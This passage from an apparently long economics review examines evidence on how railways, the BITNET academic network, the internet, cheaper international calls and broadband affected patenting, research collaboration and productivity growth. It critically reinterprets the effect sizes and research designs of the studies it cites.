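The benefits went to places that already had more resources. The estimated effect was 0.066 in the north and 0.006, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the south and the islands. Unlike in Sweden, joint patents didn't increase.

Martinez and colleagues think that railways raised patenting by concentrating people, because after a station opened, population grew sooner than patents per head did. This agrees with Perlman's account and fits the long delay, since towns take decades to grow, whereas trains could deliver magazines immediately. However, few Italians travelled by train before the 1890s, so the railways may also have carried little information. In France, railways spread knowledge from Paris to smaller towns much faster, according to Tsiachtsiras, whom Martinez and colleagues cite. Chiopris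 found that in Germany they increased the number of publications, partly because scholars could travel more.

The Italian study can't separate the telegraph's effect from the railway's either. Martinez and colleagues compare places that were equally far from a post office before the railway came, so if a telegraph office opened along with the station, the 0.035 estimate would include its effect.

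## Early email between universities: BITNET

BITNET was a computer network that let people at different universities exchange email and files in the 1980s, before most of them could use the internet. Because it carried only messages and files, its effect on research is much easier to interpret than a railway's.

Ira Fuchs and Greydon Freeman started BITNET in May 1981 by linking the City University of New York with Yale. The name stood for "Because It's There Network". Members could send email, instant messages, text files and programs, and the most popular feature was the mailing lists, which covered almost 3,000 topics. Members used the organic chemistry list, for example, to share papers and programs and to look for people to work with. Three American universities were members in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 in 1990. The network shut down in 1996, after the internet had made it redundant.

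Universities joined BITNET at different times, so economists can compare those that had already joined with those that joined later. This is fairer than comparing them with universities that never joined. The directors of university computing centres decided whether to join, after Fuchs and Freeman approached them by letter and phone, and the scientists who would use the network mostly had no say. This makes it less likely that universities joined because their researchers were about to become unusually productive.

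Institutions did not join BITNET in random order. Each new member had to lease a phone line to an existing member, at a cost that depended on the distance. Research universities also joined much sooner than other colleges. *The Diffusion of IT in Higher Education* (Winkler, Levin and Stephan, 2009) reports that 81% of American research and medical institutions had joined by October 1990, against 25% of master's-level institutions and 13% of liberal arts colleges.

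### Patents around newly connected universities

Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*) measured BITNET's effect on patents. The design is similar to that of the patent library study, which Nagler and Watzinger also worked on. They counted university-owned patents filed by inventors within 15 miles, per 100,000 local residents, from five years before each university joined BITNET to four years after. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change with that around universities that had not yet joined.

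Patenting in the two groups followed similar paths in the five years before a university joined. A gap opened the year after it joined and kept widening. The delay may reflect the time inventions take, but the network also became more useful as more universities joined. The gain averaged 0.30 university patents a year per 100,000 residents over the year of joining and the next four, with a rough 95% range of 0.14 to 0.46. That is about half a patent a year per university, or some 180 a year in total if all 365 gained equally.

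The estimate changes little with the method or sample. It stays at 0.30 if the comparison group includes only universities that joined after the five-year period had ended. Newer methods for technologies that reach places at different dates give 0.34 to 0.41, and leaving out the 25 universities with the highest patenting rates gives 0.25.

### One estimate, several percentages

A gain of 0.30 can look modest or enormous as a percentage, depending on the base. The table shows four percentages the study supports and the question each one answers.

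| Percentage | Base | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.88, the connected universities' average after joining | What share of their later patents came from BITNET? |
| About 52% | 0.58, the same average without the gain | How much more did they patent than they would have, if both groups would have gained the same number of patents? |
| 77% | 0.39, the average in the year before joining | How large was the gain relative to where universities started? |
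| About 11% | None, because a Poisson regression estimates the percentage directly | How much more did they patent than they would have, if both groups would have grown by the same percentage? |

Wernsdorf and colleagues report the 34% figure, which implies an average of 0.88. That average already includes the gain of 0.30, so 34% understates the increase. Without the gain, the average would be 0.58, and the increase about 52%. One of their appendix charts also gives about 50%, probably for this reason. The 77% figure overstates the network's effect, since these numbers suggest patenting would have risen from about 0.39 to 0.58 anyway.

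The 11% rests on a different assumption about what would have happened without BITNET. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university goes from 4 patents to 8 after joining, while one that hasn't joined goes from 1 to 1.8. If both would have gained the same number of patents without BITNET, the connected university would have reached 4.8, so BITNET added 3.2, or 67%. If both would have grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 7.2, so BITNET added 0.8, or 11%.

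The choice matters because early members tended to patent more to begin with. The matching trends before joining favour the equal-number assumption, because equal percentage growth from different starting points would have made the trends diverge in those years too. But if university patenting grew slowly at first and faster later, that early divergence could have been too small to notice.

Wernsdorf and colleagues also matched universities by how much they patented before joining, and the estimate changed little, to 0.29. However, the matching sorted universities into only five bands and removed 737 of 531,063 observations, so it probably didn't make the groups much more alike. Wernsdorf and colleagues report the 11% in a footnote, without a standard error, and attribute the gap between it and the larger figures to the many universities that hardly patented. BITNET probably raised university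 patenting by between a tenth and a half, and the lower end is the safer figure to apply to other technologies.

### New partners

Patents with more than one inventor account for 0.23 of the 0.30, and patents by lone inventors for the other 0.07. Patents by teams with at least one new member account for 0.18. Wernsdorf and colleagues conclude that BITNET worked mainly by bringing new teams together.

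The split between new and old teams is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Wernsdorf and colleagues count a team as new even if a professor only added one student to an existing team. New teams produced 82% of joint patents (0.18 of 0.22) in the year before universities joined BITNET and about 78% of the increase afterwards, so the mix of teams hardly changed even though joint patents rose a lot. The paper says that new teams gained more in relative terms, but going by its published averages, existing teams seem to have gained at least as much.

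The partners' locations are better evidence. Joint patents with inventors near other BITNET universities rose by 0.10 from an average of 0.01, while all other joint patents rose by 0.13 from an average of 0.21. Citations show a similar pattern. Before universities joined, 41% of the citations in their patents were to patents by inventors near BITNET universities, but these made up 71% of the increase in citations after joining. Some of this may be relabelling, because a long-standing partnership moved into the BITNET category as soon as the partner's university joined. That should have affected the comparison universities too, so it probably doesn't explain a rise this large.

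Nearly all the extra patents were close to science. Patents that cited a scientific article, or cited another patent that did, rose by 0.29, while all other university patents rose by 0.01. If universities had just been pushing staff to patent more, both kinds should have risen. Wernsdorf (2025), in *Knowledge Flows in Science and Innovation*, argues that inventors find it hard to turn scientific results into inventions, partly because much scientific knowledge is tacit, and that collaborating by email can help them do so.

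The extra patents were also more novel, on one measure, than those that came from patent libraries. Patents containing a word new to American patenting rose by 0.11, doubling their earlier average. The libraries had no detectable effect on such patents.

BITNET raised patenting far more around universities outside cities than around those in cities. The gain, adjusted for population, was 0.58 around universities in less densely populated areas and 0.05 around the rest. Dividing by population exaggerates this contrast, since one extra patent raises the per-person rate much more in a small college town than in Boston. But the gain outside cities was also larger relative to usual patenting there, at about 120% of the sample average, compared with 40% in cities. Researchers in big cities could already find partners nearby, so email added less.

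### Less-cited patents, and company inventors

The average patent from a connected university received about 13% fewer citations than it otherwise would have. If BITNET had no effect on the patents that universities would have filed anyway, the extra patents must have received roughly a third fewer citations than the others. The extra patents still had some value, because total citations to university patents rose. The drop in citations per patent was half as large when the comparison group included only universities that joined after the five-year period ended.

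Companies mostly couldn't use BITNET, so a rise in their patenting near newly connected universities would suggest that something other than BITNET was raising patenting in the area. The estimated rise was 0.08 patents per 100,000 residents, less than 1% of the usual level. Wernsdorf and colleagues note that this estimate is imprecise, since its 95% range includes the rise of 0.30 they found for universities.

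Companies took out about 9.3 patents a year per 100,000 residents, so the top of the range is a rise of about 7%. The test would probably have detected a regional boom that raised everyone's patenting by 11%, but it might have missed a smaller one. It can't rule out a change that affected only universities.

There is also no sign that the universities' gains spread to nearby companies, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small effect. Wernsdorf and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of companies' research teams, in which basic internet access did not make inventors more productive. They suggest that BITNET reduced communication costs more than basic internet access did.

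### The Bayh-Dole Act and research money

In 1980, the year before BITNET started, the Bayh-Dole Act let American universities own patents on federally funded research, and university patenting then changed a great deal. But the act applied to every university at once, so it can explain the results only if each university happened to respond to it just after joining BITNET.

If the same ambitious administrators prioritised both computing and patenting, the gain attributed to BITNET could have come from technology transfer offices, which handle a university's patents and licences. Wernsdorf and colleagues tested this by controlling for whether a university had staff for this work, which changed the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.29. Universities that had such staff at some point gained 0.60 and the others 0.18, but the two gains were similar relative to usual patenting. Controlling for whether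 universities shared royalties with their inventors also made little difference.

Research funding is harder to rule out, because an increase in a university's grants could pay for both a network connection and more inventions. When Wernsdorf and colleagues controlled for the number of faculty, the estimate in plain patent counts fell from 0.50 to 0.35, though the sample also changed. Their data on federal funding cover less than 4% of the observations, mainly from universities that patented more than most. Controlling for federal funding gave an estimate of 1.34, but they don't report an estimate for the same universities without that control.

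Their other test is more convincing. Patents must acknowledge federal funding, so if a surge in federal grants had caused the increase, federally funded patents should have risen much more than others. Patents that acknowledged federal money rose by half, while those known to have no link to it rose by about three-quarters. Extra money from states, companies or universities' own budgets could still have contributed, and Wernsdorf and colleagues accept that funding may explain part of the result.

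Universities that leased a phone line for BITNET may also have been buying better computers. Personal computers and TeX, a program for typesetting papers, spread in the same decade and also made joint work easier. The patent study doesn't test for these other influences, but an earlier study of scientific papers does.

### Co-authors in electrical engineering

In *Restructuring Research* (2006; journal version 2008), Agrawal and Goldfarb examined whether BITNET led researchers at different universities to write papers together. They collected 16,495 papers from seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991, and identified 270 American universities among the authors' employers. For each of the 36,315 possible pairs of universities, they recorded whether the pair published a joint paper in each year.

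After both universities in a pair had joined, joint papers became about 40% more common, or 50% before controlling for changes in the size of their engineering departments. These percentages seem to be relative to the average number of joint papers. Relative to the share of pairs with any joint paper, which is what the regression measured, the 40% would be about 50%. A Poisson model gives 37%, so this result depends less on the choice of model than the patent result does. With 225 of the universities connected by 1990, the increase amounts to only about 17 more collaborating pairs a year in these journals.

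Joint papers between two universities did not increase when only one of them had joined BITNET. This is hard to explain if the gains came from better computers or an ambitious administration, since either should have made a university's researchers more attractive partners whether or not the other university had email. Collaboration also did not increase significantly in the years before both had joined. It rose a little in the year afterwards and more in the two years after that.

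Agrawal and Goldfarb divided universities into three equal groups, ranked by their grants from the National Science Foundation. Joint papers between top and middle universities rose by 133%. Pairs of middle universities showed a smaller and less certain rise, and other pairs showed none. After joining, middle universities also published more papers in total in these journals, but top universities did not. The estimate for middle universities is only marginally significant. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at top universities had the grants and expensive equipment, and could now send data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. They didn't test this explanation directly.

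Among pairs of a top and a middle university, the gain was at least six times as large when the two were less than 100 kilometres apart, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area or the University of Pennsylvania and Drexel in Philadelphia, as when they were farther away. Email seems to have worked best for people who could also meet, since distant pairs should have gained most if it had simply replaced travel.

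Many of the partners also already knew each other. In a sample of 163 collaborations, a significant share involved researchers who had once worked at the same university, mostly as professor and student. So BITNET probably kept relationships going more often than it introduced strangers.

These results don't show that engineers produced more research. The seven journals published a roughly constant number of papers, so an extra joint paper took the place of another, and Agrawal and Goldfarb say they can't tell whether BITNET raised overall productivity. Their study is strong evidence about who worked with whom, but evidence on output has to come from data on individual scientists.

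### How much life scientists published

Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, followed 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions. They found no significant effect of BITNET on how many papers the average scientist published, but some groups seemed to gain. Output rose by 13% for women, 17% at universities ranked 26th to 50th and 6% at those ranked lower, but did not rise at the top 25. It also rose by about 16% for scientists 9 to 14 years past their doctorates, but not for the most senior.

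Ding and colleagues suggest that email mattered most to people with fewer colleagues nearby or less freedom to move. Women also gained about 14% more new co-authors from BITNET than men did. However, women did not start publishing in more prestigious journals, while scientists at the top 25 universities did.

These results need some caution because Ding and colleagues mainly compared scientists who had access with others who didn't, controlling for factors such as experience and past publications. They say that comparing each scientist with his or her own earlier record gave largely similar results. They also tested ten groups of scientists, three outcomes and two technologies (BITNET and internet domain names), and a few of those sixty estimates would look significant by chance.

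The average effect also changed between versions. The abstract of the 2010 journal article, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, reports that BITNET raised scientists' productivity overall. By then the sample had shrunk to 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions. The larger gains for women and for scientists outside elite universities appear in both versions, which makes them somewhat more credible than the average effect.

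In a 2010 journal article, Winkler and two of the three other researchers from that study instead used a national survey of people with doctorates. They found some support for the idea that BITNET and later technologies raised publishing by life scientists, particularly at less research-intensive institutions, but no support for a larger gain among women.

Their data are less suited to the question. The 1983 survey counted papers from 1981 and 1982, and the next one they used counted papers from 1990 to 1995, so the data miss most of the years when universities joined BITNET. The surveys also defined a publication differently from one another and didn't record co-authors, so a shift towards joint papers could look like a rise in output.

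## The internet in firms, regions and remote teams

Most companies went online only when the commercial internet spread, from about 1995. Whether it helped them as much as BITNET helped universities depends on what researchers measure. Some studies measure whether people in different places worked together more, others whether they invented more in total, and others whether the inventions were better. In a hypothetical case, a foreign laboratory produces 100 patents a year and headquarters collaborates on 27 of them. If that number rises to 33 after phone calls become cheaper, collaboration has risen by 22%, but the laboratory still produces 100 patents a year.

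### Colleagues at other sites

Chris Forman and Nicolas van Zeebroeck's *From Wires to Partners* (2012) followed the research teams of American firms from 1992 to 1998, as their sites gained basic internet access (email and the web). Sites were more likely to produce joint patents with the firm's other sites after they went online. There was no such link for patents by single-site teams or lone inventors. If firms had connected their busiest laboratories first, all three kinds of patent should have risen. The pattern therefore suggests that the internet made it easier to coordinate work over a distance, but there is no sign that it made inventors more productive in general.

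Inventors can also use a distant colleague's work without joining a team. In *Digital technology adoption and knowledge flows within firms*, Forman and van Zeebroeck studied pairs of sites belonging to the same manufacturing firm. Every second year from 1992 to 1998, they recorded whether new patents from one site cited any patent the other had produced in the previous ten years. No pair had both sites online in 1994, but 12% did in 1996 and 70% did in 1998.

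Excluding patents that the two sites produced together, one site cited the other in 6.7% of cases. Once both sites were online, the likelihood of a citation rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 17.6%, with a rough 95% range of 0.3 to 2.1 points. A connection at the citing site alone made no detectable difference. Inventors there could search the web but couldn't email the other site, which suggests the gain came from asking colleagues questions rather than from reading. However, the other site may have put its documents online only once it had a connection. Agrawal and Goldfarb found the same pattern with BITNET, which increased joint papers only when both universities had joined.

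Citations did not rise before both sites were online, and citations between inventors in the same city did not rise afterwards. This is evidence against the possibility that firms simply connected sites just as they began pushing them to cooperate. A check using instrumental variables is less helpful. Forman and van Zeebroeck used local telephone regulation and the number of nearby connections to ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, because both affected how easily a firm could get online. The estimate jumped from 1.2 points to 15, more than twice the average likelihood of a citation. That is hard to believe for a typical pair of sites, and they suggest that it applies only to pairs whose decisions to connect depended on those local conditions.

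The gain also required that both sites work on similar technologies or that the citing site work in a broad range of fields. In the 1990s, Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned that easier communication might split science into narrower groups, because people would use it to reach others like themselves. The results fit that warning, though they don't show that inventors talked less to people in other fields.

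### Time zones and the price of a call

Telephone calls became much cheaper in the same period. Many countries had a single national phone company until governments opened the market to competitors, which the United States, Britain and Japan did in the 1980s and most of western Europe did in 1998. Calls between two countries cost 30–40% less once both had opened their markets. *Barriers to Knowledge Creation in the Multinational Firm* (Bircan, Javorcik and Pauly, 2024) uses these dates to study research inside multinational companies. Its data cover 509,884 inventions from 1980 to 2014 that firms patented in the United States, Europe and Japan.

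For each foreign affiliate, they calculated the share of its patents that included an inventor from the headquarters country. They compared affiliates in the same country whose headquarters were in different places, so a general improvement in that country's research can't explain the results. The table shows how much the share rose after both countries opened their markets, according to how many working hours the affiliate and headquarters had in common. "Experimental" technologies are those in which an above-average share of patents mention experiments or trials, as in much of chemistry. The average share was 27%.

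| Shared working hours | Rise, all technologies (percentage points) | Rough 95% range | Experimental | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 2–4 | 4.2 | −2.5 to 11.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 4–6 | 4.5 | 0.5 to 8.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 6–8 | 6.4 | 3.6 to 9.1 | 8.6 | 3.1 |

A Polish affiliate of a German firm would therefore gain 6.4 points, and a Japanese affiliate of the same firm 2.6. Estimates based on call prices are similar. The average price fell by about 89% between 1990 and 2003, which implies a rise of 7.8 points for the Polish affiliate and no detectable change for the Japanese one.

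These results suggest that live conversation mattered. Companies in western Europe were adopting email at about the time their phone markets opened. But an email, unlike a phone call, doesn't require both people to be awake, so email should have helped Tokyo and Berlin at least as much as Warsaw and Berlin. Before the markets opened, collaboration followed similar trends in both kinds of affiliate. The gap took about five years to appear, which is plausible for starting a project and turning it into a patent.

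In affiliates that shared many working hours with headquarters, cheaper calls helped inventors with shorter track records more than the quarter who had filed the most patents before 1990. BITNET similarly helped middle-ranked universities more than top ones. In both cases, those who gained most had been less sought after as partners. Bircan and colleagues suggest that when communication was expensive, headquarters paid for it only to work with inventors who had already proved themselves.

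Bakkali, van Zeebroeck and Cincera (2024), in *The Inverted U-Shaped Relationship between broadband penetration and International R&D Collaboration*, compared 19 rich countries between 2000 and 2015 and found that patents with inventors in more than one country rose with broadband use up to a point and then declined. This is a correlation among a small number of countries, so it doesn't show that too much broadband discourages collaboration.

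### Did the internet produce more patents?

Forman and colleagues compared patenting in about 2,500 American counties in 1990–1995, before businesses had the internet, and in 2000–2005. They measured internet use by the share of workplaces with over 100 employees that had adopted at least two online business applications, such as purchasing or technical support, by 2000. This share averaged 9%.

Patenting became more concentrated over the decade. The top three counties' share of all patents rose from 8.5% to 12.2%, and the top 1% of counties' share from 36% to 42%. Forman and colleagues report that patenting grew by 27% overall and by 50% in the top quarter of counties. These must be averages that count every county equally, regardless of how many patents it has. The top quarter had about 95% of all patents, so if their combined total had grown by 50%, the national total would have grown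 by more than 40%.

Patents did not clearly grow faster in counties whose firms used the internet more. Counties with internet use one standard deviation (13 percentage points) higher had about 2% more growth in patents over the decade, with a rough 95% range of −1% to +6%. When patents are weighted by citations, the difference is between 3% and 4% and only just statistically significant.

The internet is more clearly linked to where patenting grew. Counties with few patents fell behind less if their firms used the internet heavily. Where few firms had adopted it, patenting grew 5.4% more in counties that had started at the 90th percentile of patenting than in those that had started at the 25th. Among counties at the 90th percentile of internet adoption, the difference was only 0.4%.

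The internet weakened the trend towards concentration mostly through patents whose inventors lived more than 50 miles apart. The effect was almost three times as large for these patents as for patents by teams who lived closer together. Forman and colleagues say that the link disappears for nearby teams, but it does so only when they weight patents by citations. For lone inventors, internet use went with more concentration.

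The comparison can't rule out that firms in some counties were becoming more ambitious and therefore both bought advanced software and filed more patents. University patents provide a partial check, because the data on internet use cover only companies. In counties with few earlier patents, internet use one standard deviation higher went with about 5% more growth in company patents and no extra growth in university patents, which is the pattern expected if the internet was the cause. But concentration weakened about as much for university patents as for company patents, although the university estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Forman and colleagues also note that the internet, like cheap post, could simply have made it easier to apply for patents.

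The best estimate of broadband's effect within firms comes from Magelssen, Ballesteros and Troyer (2024), *The Comparative Impact of Headquarters and Subsidiaries in Managing R&D*. The study uses confidential reports that 78 multinational firms write for tax authorities to justify the prices their units charge one another. The reports identify who manages each research subsidiary, which is normally hard for outsiders to observe. Other subsidiaries managed more than 70% of the 1,004 research subsidiaries, and headquarters managed the rest. Broadband, which could carry data up to 20 times faster than dial-up, reached the 53 countries in the study at different times between 1997 and 2011.

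When broadband arrived, patents rose by 24.7% in research units managed by another subsidiary and did not change significantly in units managed by headquarters. Patents did not rise significantly when the research unit had broadband but its manager did not. So here too the benefit seems to have come from contact between two units that both had broadband, not from what one unit could find online. Units managed by another subsidiary also increased their citations to their manager's earlier patents after broadband arrived, by 17.4% more than units managed by headquarters did. Research funding did not differ significantly, so it probably doesn't explain the gain.

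Comparing the two kinds of unit is useful because anything else that raised patenting across a country when broadband arrived should have helped both. But firms chose which units headquarters would manage, and those units had more patents to begin with. Magelssen and colleagues matched units on characteristics such as distance from their manager, and found similar results within the United States using broadband dates for each postal area. They suggest that headquarters may already have been getting most of what it could from its own units. The gains were not significantly larger for units far from their manager, which is surprising if broadband worked mainly by overcoming distance.

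### Citations closer to home

Wilkinson and Arcaute (2023) found in *Revealing the spatial extent of patent citations in the UK* that British inventions from after 1994 were cited more locally than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the internet had made distance matter less. They matched each patent that cited a British invention with a random non-citing patent from the same field and year, then tested how well distance predicted which of the two had made the citation. For inventions from before 1994, a patent from 50 to 100 miles away was 6.1 percentage points less likely to be the citing one than a patent from within 25 miles. For inventions from after 1994, the gap was 17.5 points.

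They conclude that technology has reinforced the effect of distance, but they have no data on who used the internet. They split the data at 1994 because it was the middle year in their sample. They also used the dates of the cited inventions, so the "before" group includes inventions from around 1990 that people may have found online and cited in the 2000s. In five shorter periods from 1977 to 2012, the gap was about 9, 5, 13, 15 and 20 points. It grew in the internet years, but it had shrunk between the first and second periods.

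Distance beyond 50 miles made little further difference. For the later inventions, the gap was 17.5 points at 50 to 100 miles and 15.1 points beyond 5,000 miles. Inventors within about 25 miles pulled ahead of everyone else. This could happen even if email made people everywhere easier to reach, as long as it helped most between people who also met in person. Agrawal and Goldfarb's results for BITNET fit this explanation, since its largest gains were between universities less than 100 kilometres apart. Another possible cause is shorter product cycles, which make quick access to new information more valuable.

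The finding also depends on which citations are counted. Across the whole period, distance made no detectable difference for the most-cited quarter of British inventions. In biotechnology and medical technology it made little or no difference, perhaps because inventors in those fields write down more of what they know. The British data mostly cover citations between strangers, whereas Forman and van Zeebroeck studied colleagues in the same firm, who worked on shared projects and could more easily find out whom to ask.

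### Better inventions, or only more shared ones?

The extra patents from BITNET received fewer citations than the others, so more collaboration does not necessarily produce better work. In multinational firms, though, patents with inventors from headquarters seem to be better than average. They make up 29.8% of affiliates' patents but 40.9% when weighted by citations, so on average they get about 60% more citations than affiliates' other patents. That could be because collaboration improves inventions or because headquarters joins the most promising projects.

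Bircan and colleagues tested whether patent quality rose when calls became cheaper. They count a patent as a breakthrough if it scores in the top 10% on a measure of how much its wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. For an affiliate that shared a full working day with headquarters, the share of breakthroughs rose by around 2 percentage points, from an average of 22%.

This result is much less secure than the one for collaboration. When they grouped affiliates by shared hours, those with four to six hours had a rise of 5.1 points, while those with six to eight had a rise of only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. If conversation produced the breakthroughs, the second group should have gained at least as much. They also report a rise in the number of breakthroughs, but they calculate it with a transformation much like adding one to every count before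 taking logarithms, so Chen and Roth's objection applies.

Teams also grew by about 3% in affiliates that shared a full day with headquarters, and the extra members came from headquarters. Some of any improvement in patent quality may therefore reflect more people working on each patent rather than higher productivity.

Lin, Frey and Wu, in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (2023), analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the previous half-century. They found that teams spread across cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, in every field and period and at every team size. They rated a paper or patent as more disruptive when later work cited it without also citing its sources.

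They also found that team members in different cities tended to collaborate on late, technical stages, such as analysing data, and were less likely to conceive ideas or design the research together. This fits the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, since a data file is easy to send but a half-formed idea is easier to work out in person.

The internet could have increased the number of breakthroughs even if remote teams succeed less often than local ones. Suppose that 100 local teams produce 10 breakthroughs and that email makes possible another 50 remote teams, which produce 4. The overall success rate falls from 10% to 9.3%, but the total rises from 10 to 14. If the members of the remote teams would otherwise have worked in local teams, however, the total could fall. Disruption is also a narrow measure of quality, because a paper that combines two established methods can be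 very useful and still score low.

Brucks and Levav's *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation* (2022) reports experiments that randomly assigned people to work in person or by video, so the results don't depend on who chooses to work remotely. In the laboratory, 602 people worked in pairs to think of creative uses for an everyday product. The pairs on video came up with about 15% fewer creative ideas than those in the same room, but were no worse at choosing their best idea. In a field experiment with 1,490 engineers in five countries, pairs on video also generated fewer ideas.

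The researchers think video calls narrow people's attention. The video pairs spent more time looking at their partner on the screen and less time looking around the room, and people who looked around more had more ideas. A short brainstorming session is very different from a years-long research project, but the results fit Lin and colleagues' finding that remote colleagues share the early, conceptual work less often.

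Both studies compare remote work with working in the same place. That is the right comparison for a manager deciding whether to bring a team together, but it shows less about how cheaper communication affected people who were already far apart. Without a cheap call, a researcher in Warsaw with a colleague in Berlin often had to make an expensive call, fly or not talk. A cheap call could help them even if meeting in person would have produced more ideas.

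## From local gains to national productivity growth

Universities that joined BITNET patented more, and so did inventors near the new patent libraries. If gains like these were real and widespread, they should eventually show up in national productivity figures. No such gain appears for printing, but sixteenth-century records are poor. The United States has good records for the years when its universities and businesses went online. Productivity there grew faster for about nine years, then growth returned to its old rate while the internet kept spreading.

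### The American record

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, explains that the remark caught on because total factor productivity growth had fallen from 1.9% a year between 1948 and 1973 to 0.2% a year after that, although firms were buying more and more computers.

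Productivity growth revived in about 1995, just as businesses began to use the internet. The table combines Triplett's figure with figures from *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) and *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Huiyu Li, 2026). The sources use slightly different methods, so differences of a tenth or two of a percentage point between them are not meaningful.

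| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 1.9% | Triplett |
| 1978–1995 | 0.5% | Byrne and colleagues |
| 1995–2004 | 1.8% | Byrne and colleagues |
| 2004–2014 | 0.5% | Byrne and colleagues |
| 2005–2022 | 0.5% | Huiyu Li |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 0.7% | Huiyu Li |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows a milder surge, with growth of 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–2007 and 0.6% in 2007–2019. The surge looks milder partly because the bureau's periods follow the business cycle and so mix slow years with fast ones. Its latest figures are 1.5% for 2024 and 0.8% for 2025.

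American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown by 2.5% a year since the start of 2023, compared with 1.5% in 2005–2022 and 3.3% in 1996–2004. But Huiyu Li attributes 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth to extra investment and to firms working their staff and equipment harder. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, total factor productivity rose by 1.1% in the year to mid-2026, but fell by 0.4% when adjusted for how hard firms worked their inputs.

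American labour productivity growth slowed after 2004. Byrne and colleagues calculate that if it had continued at its 1995–2004 rate, businesses would have been producing 24% more by 2015, or an extra $3 trillion a year.

Better communication can explain only part of the surge. Labour productivity growth was 1.04 percentage points higher in 1996–1999 than in 1991–1995, according to a breakdown by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that the San Francisco Fed reproduced in 2001. Firms' greater use of information technology contributed 0.45 points, more efficient production of that technology 0.37, and efficiency gains in the rest of the economy 0.30, with small offsets elsewhere. Information technology here includes payroll software and faster chips as well as email. These figures include any gains from new ideas that arose because inventors could reach one another more easily,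 but those gains are most likely a small part of the total.

### Broadband and growth in rich countries

*Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, by Czernich, Falck and colleagues, gives a high estimate of the internet's effect on whole economies. In rich countries from 1996 to 2007, when broadband use rose by 10 percentage points, annual growth in income per head rose by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

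Fast-growing countries can afford broadband sooner, so a simple comparison would have confused cause and effect. Early broadband ran over telephone wires and television cables, so Czernich and colleagues used the reach of those older networks as an instrumental variable to predict how far broadband could spread. They combined this with the S-shaped curve that new technologies usually follow, and used only the predicted differences in broadband in their analysis.

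The size of the result is hard to believe. Rich countries had about 20 broadband subscriptions per 100 people by the end of 2007, which would imply that broadband was adding 1.8 to 3.0 percentage points to annual growth. Their income per head had been growing by roughly 2% a year, so by this estimate growth would have nearly stopped or turned negative without broadband. After 2007 broadband kept spreading, but growth slowed.

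*Broadband infrastructure and knowledge-based economic growth* (2009), a summary published by the Ifo Institute in Munich, gives the result in a more plausible form. Income per head was 2.7–3.9% higher after a country introduced broadband than before. If that gain took ten years, it added 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over that period and nothing after that. The data end in 2007, too early to show whether broadband raised income once or raised the growth rate lastingly.

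Even the smaller figure may be too high. Countries that had wired most homes by the 1990s were probably also quick to adopt dial-up internet, mobile phones and business software, any of which could have raised growth in the same years. Laying cables also counts as output, whether or not their use leads to new ideas.

### Waiting for firms to adapt

One explanation for Solow's puzzle is that firms need time to reorganise around a new technology. The usual comparison is with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Output per worker jumped only in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor to suit the work.

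The productivity surge after 1995 fits this account, but its end doesn't, because many firms had yet to adopt the internet in 2004. Byrne and colleagues suggest that the easiest gains had run out. Firms along the supply chain from factory to shop had already used computers and networks to cut stock, waste and staff. They could do that only once, so the gains raised the economy's level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Wholesale and retail trade contributed strongly to productivity growth before 2004 but subtracted from it between 2004 and 2007.

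The financial crisis doesn't explain the slowdown either. The main evidence in Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic's *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (2023) is timing. American total factor productivity grew more slowly from the end of 2004 to the end of 2007 than from then until 2019, and statistical tests put the break in early 2006. Britain, France and Germany also had faster growth in 1995–2007, then a sharp slowdown that coincided with the crisis. Fernald and colleagues think this mostly followed the American slowdown with a lag, because ideas cross borders.

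More gains may be on the way. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, found that information technology's contribution to labour productivity growth had dropped to 0.64 percentage points a year in 2004–2012, a little below its 1974–1995 level. They still concluded that the revolution was not over, mainly because chips were improving quickly.

A productivity surge is also hard to recognise while it is happening. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model estimates a 57% chance that the United States is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, and a 21% chance based on total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, its estimates were similarly uncertain, although the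 1990s surge had already begun.

This makes the slow-adoption explanation somewhat hard to test, because it can account for decades of disappointing figures but does little to predict when the gains should appear.

### Output that the statistics miss

Another possibility is that productivity kept rising and the statisticians missed it. Search engines, maps and online encyclopedias cost users nothing, so they hardly appear in measured output. Official price indexes probably also understate how fast computers improve.

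Byrne and colleagues agree that these errors are large, but point out that they can explain a slowdown only if they got worse. They estimate that the errors mattered more before 2004. Correcting for better computers, communications equipment, software and some uncounted investment, such as training, adds about 0.5 points a year to labour productivity growth in 1995–2004 and 0.2 points in 2004–2014, which makes the slowdown bigger. The later correction is smaller mainly because American production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so errors in their prices affected measured output less.

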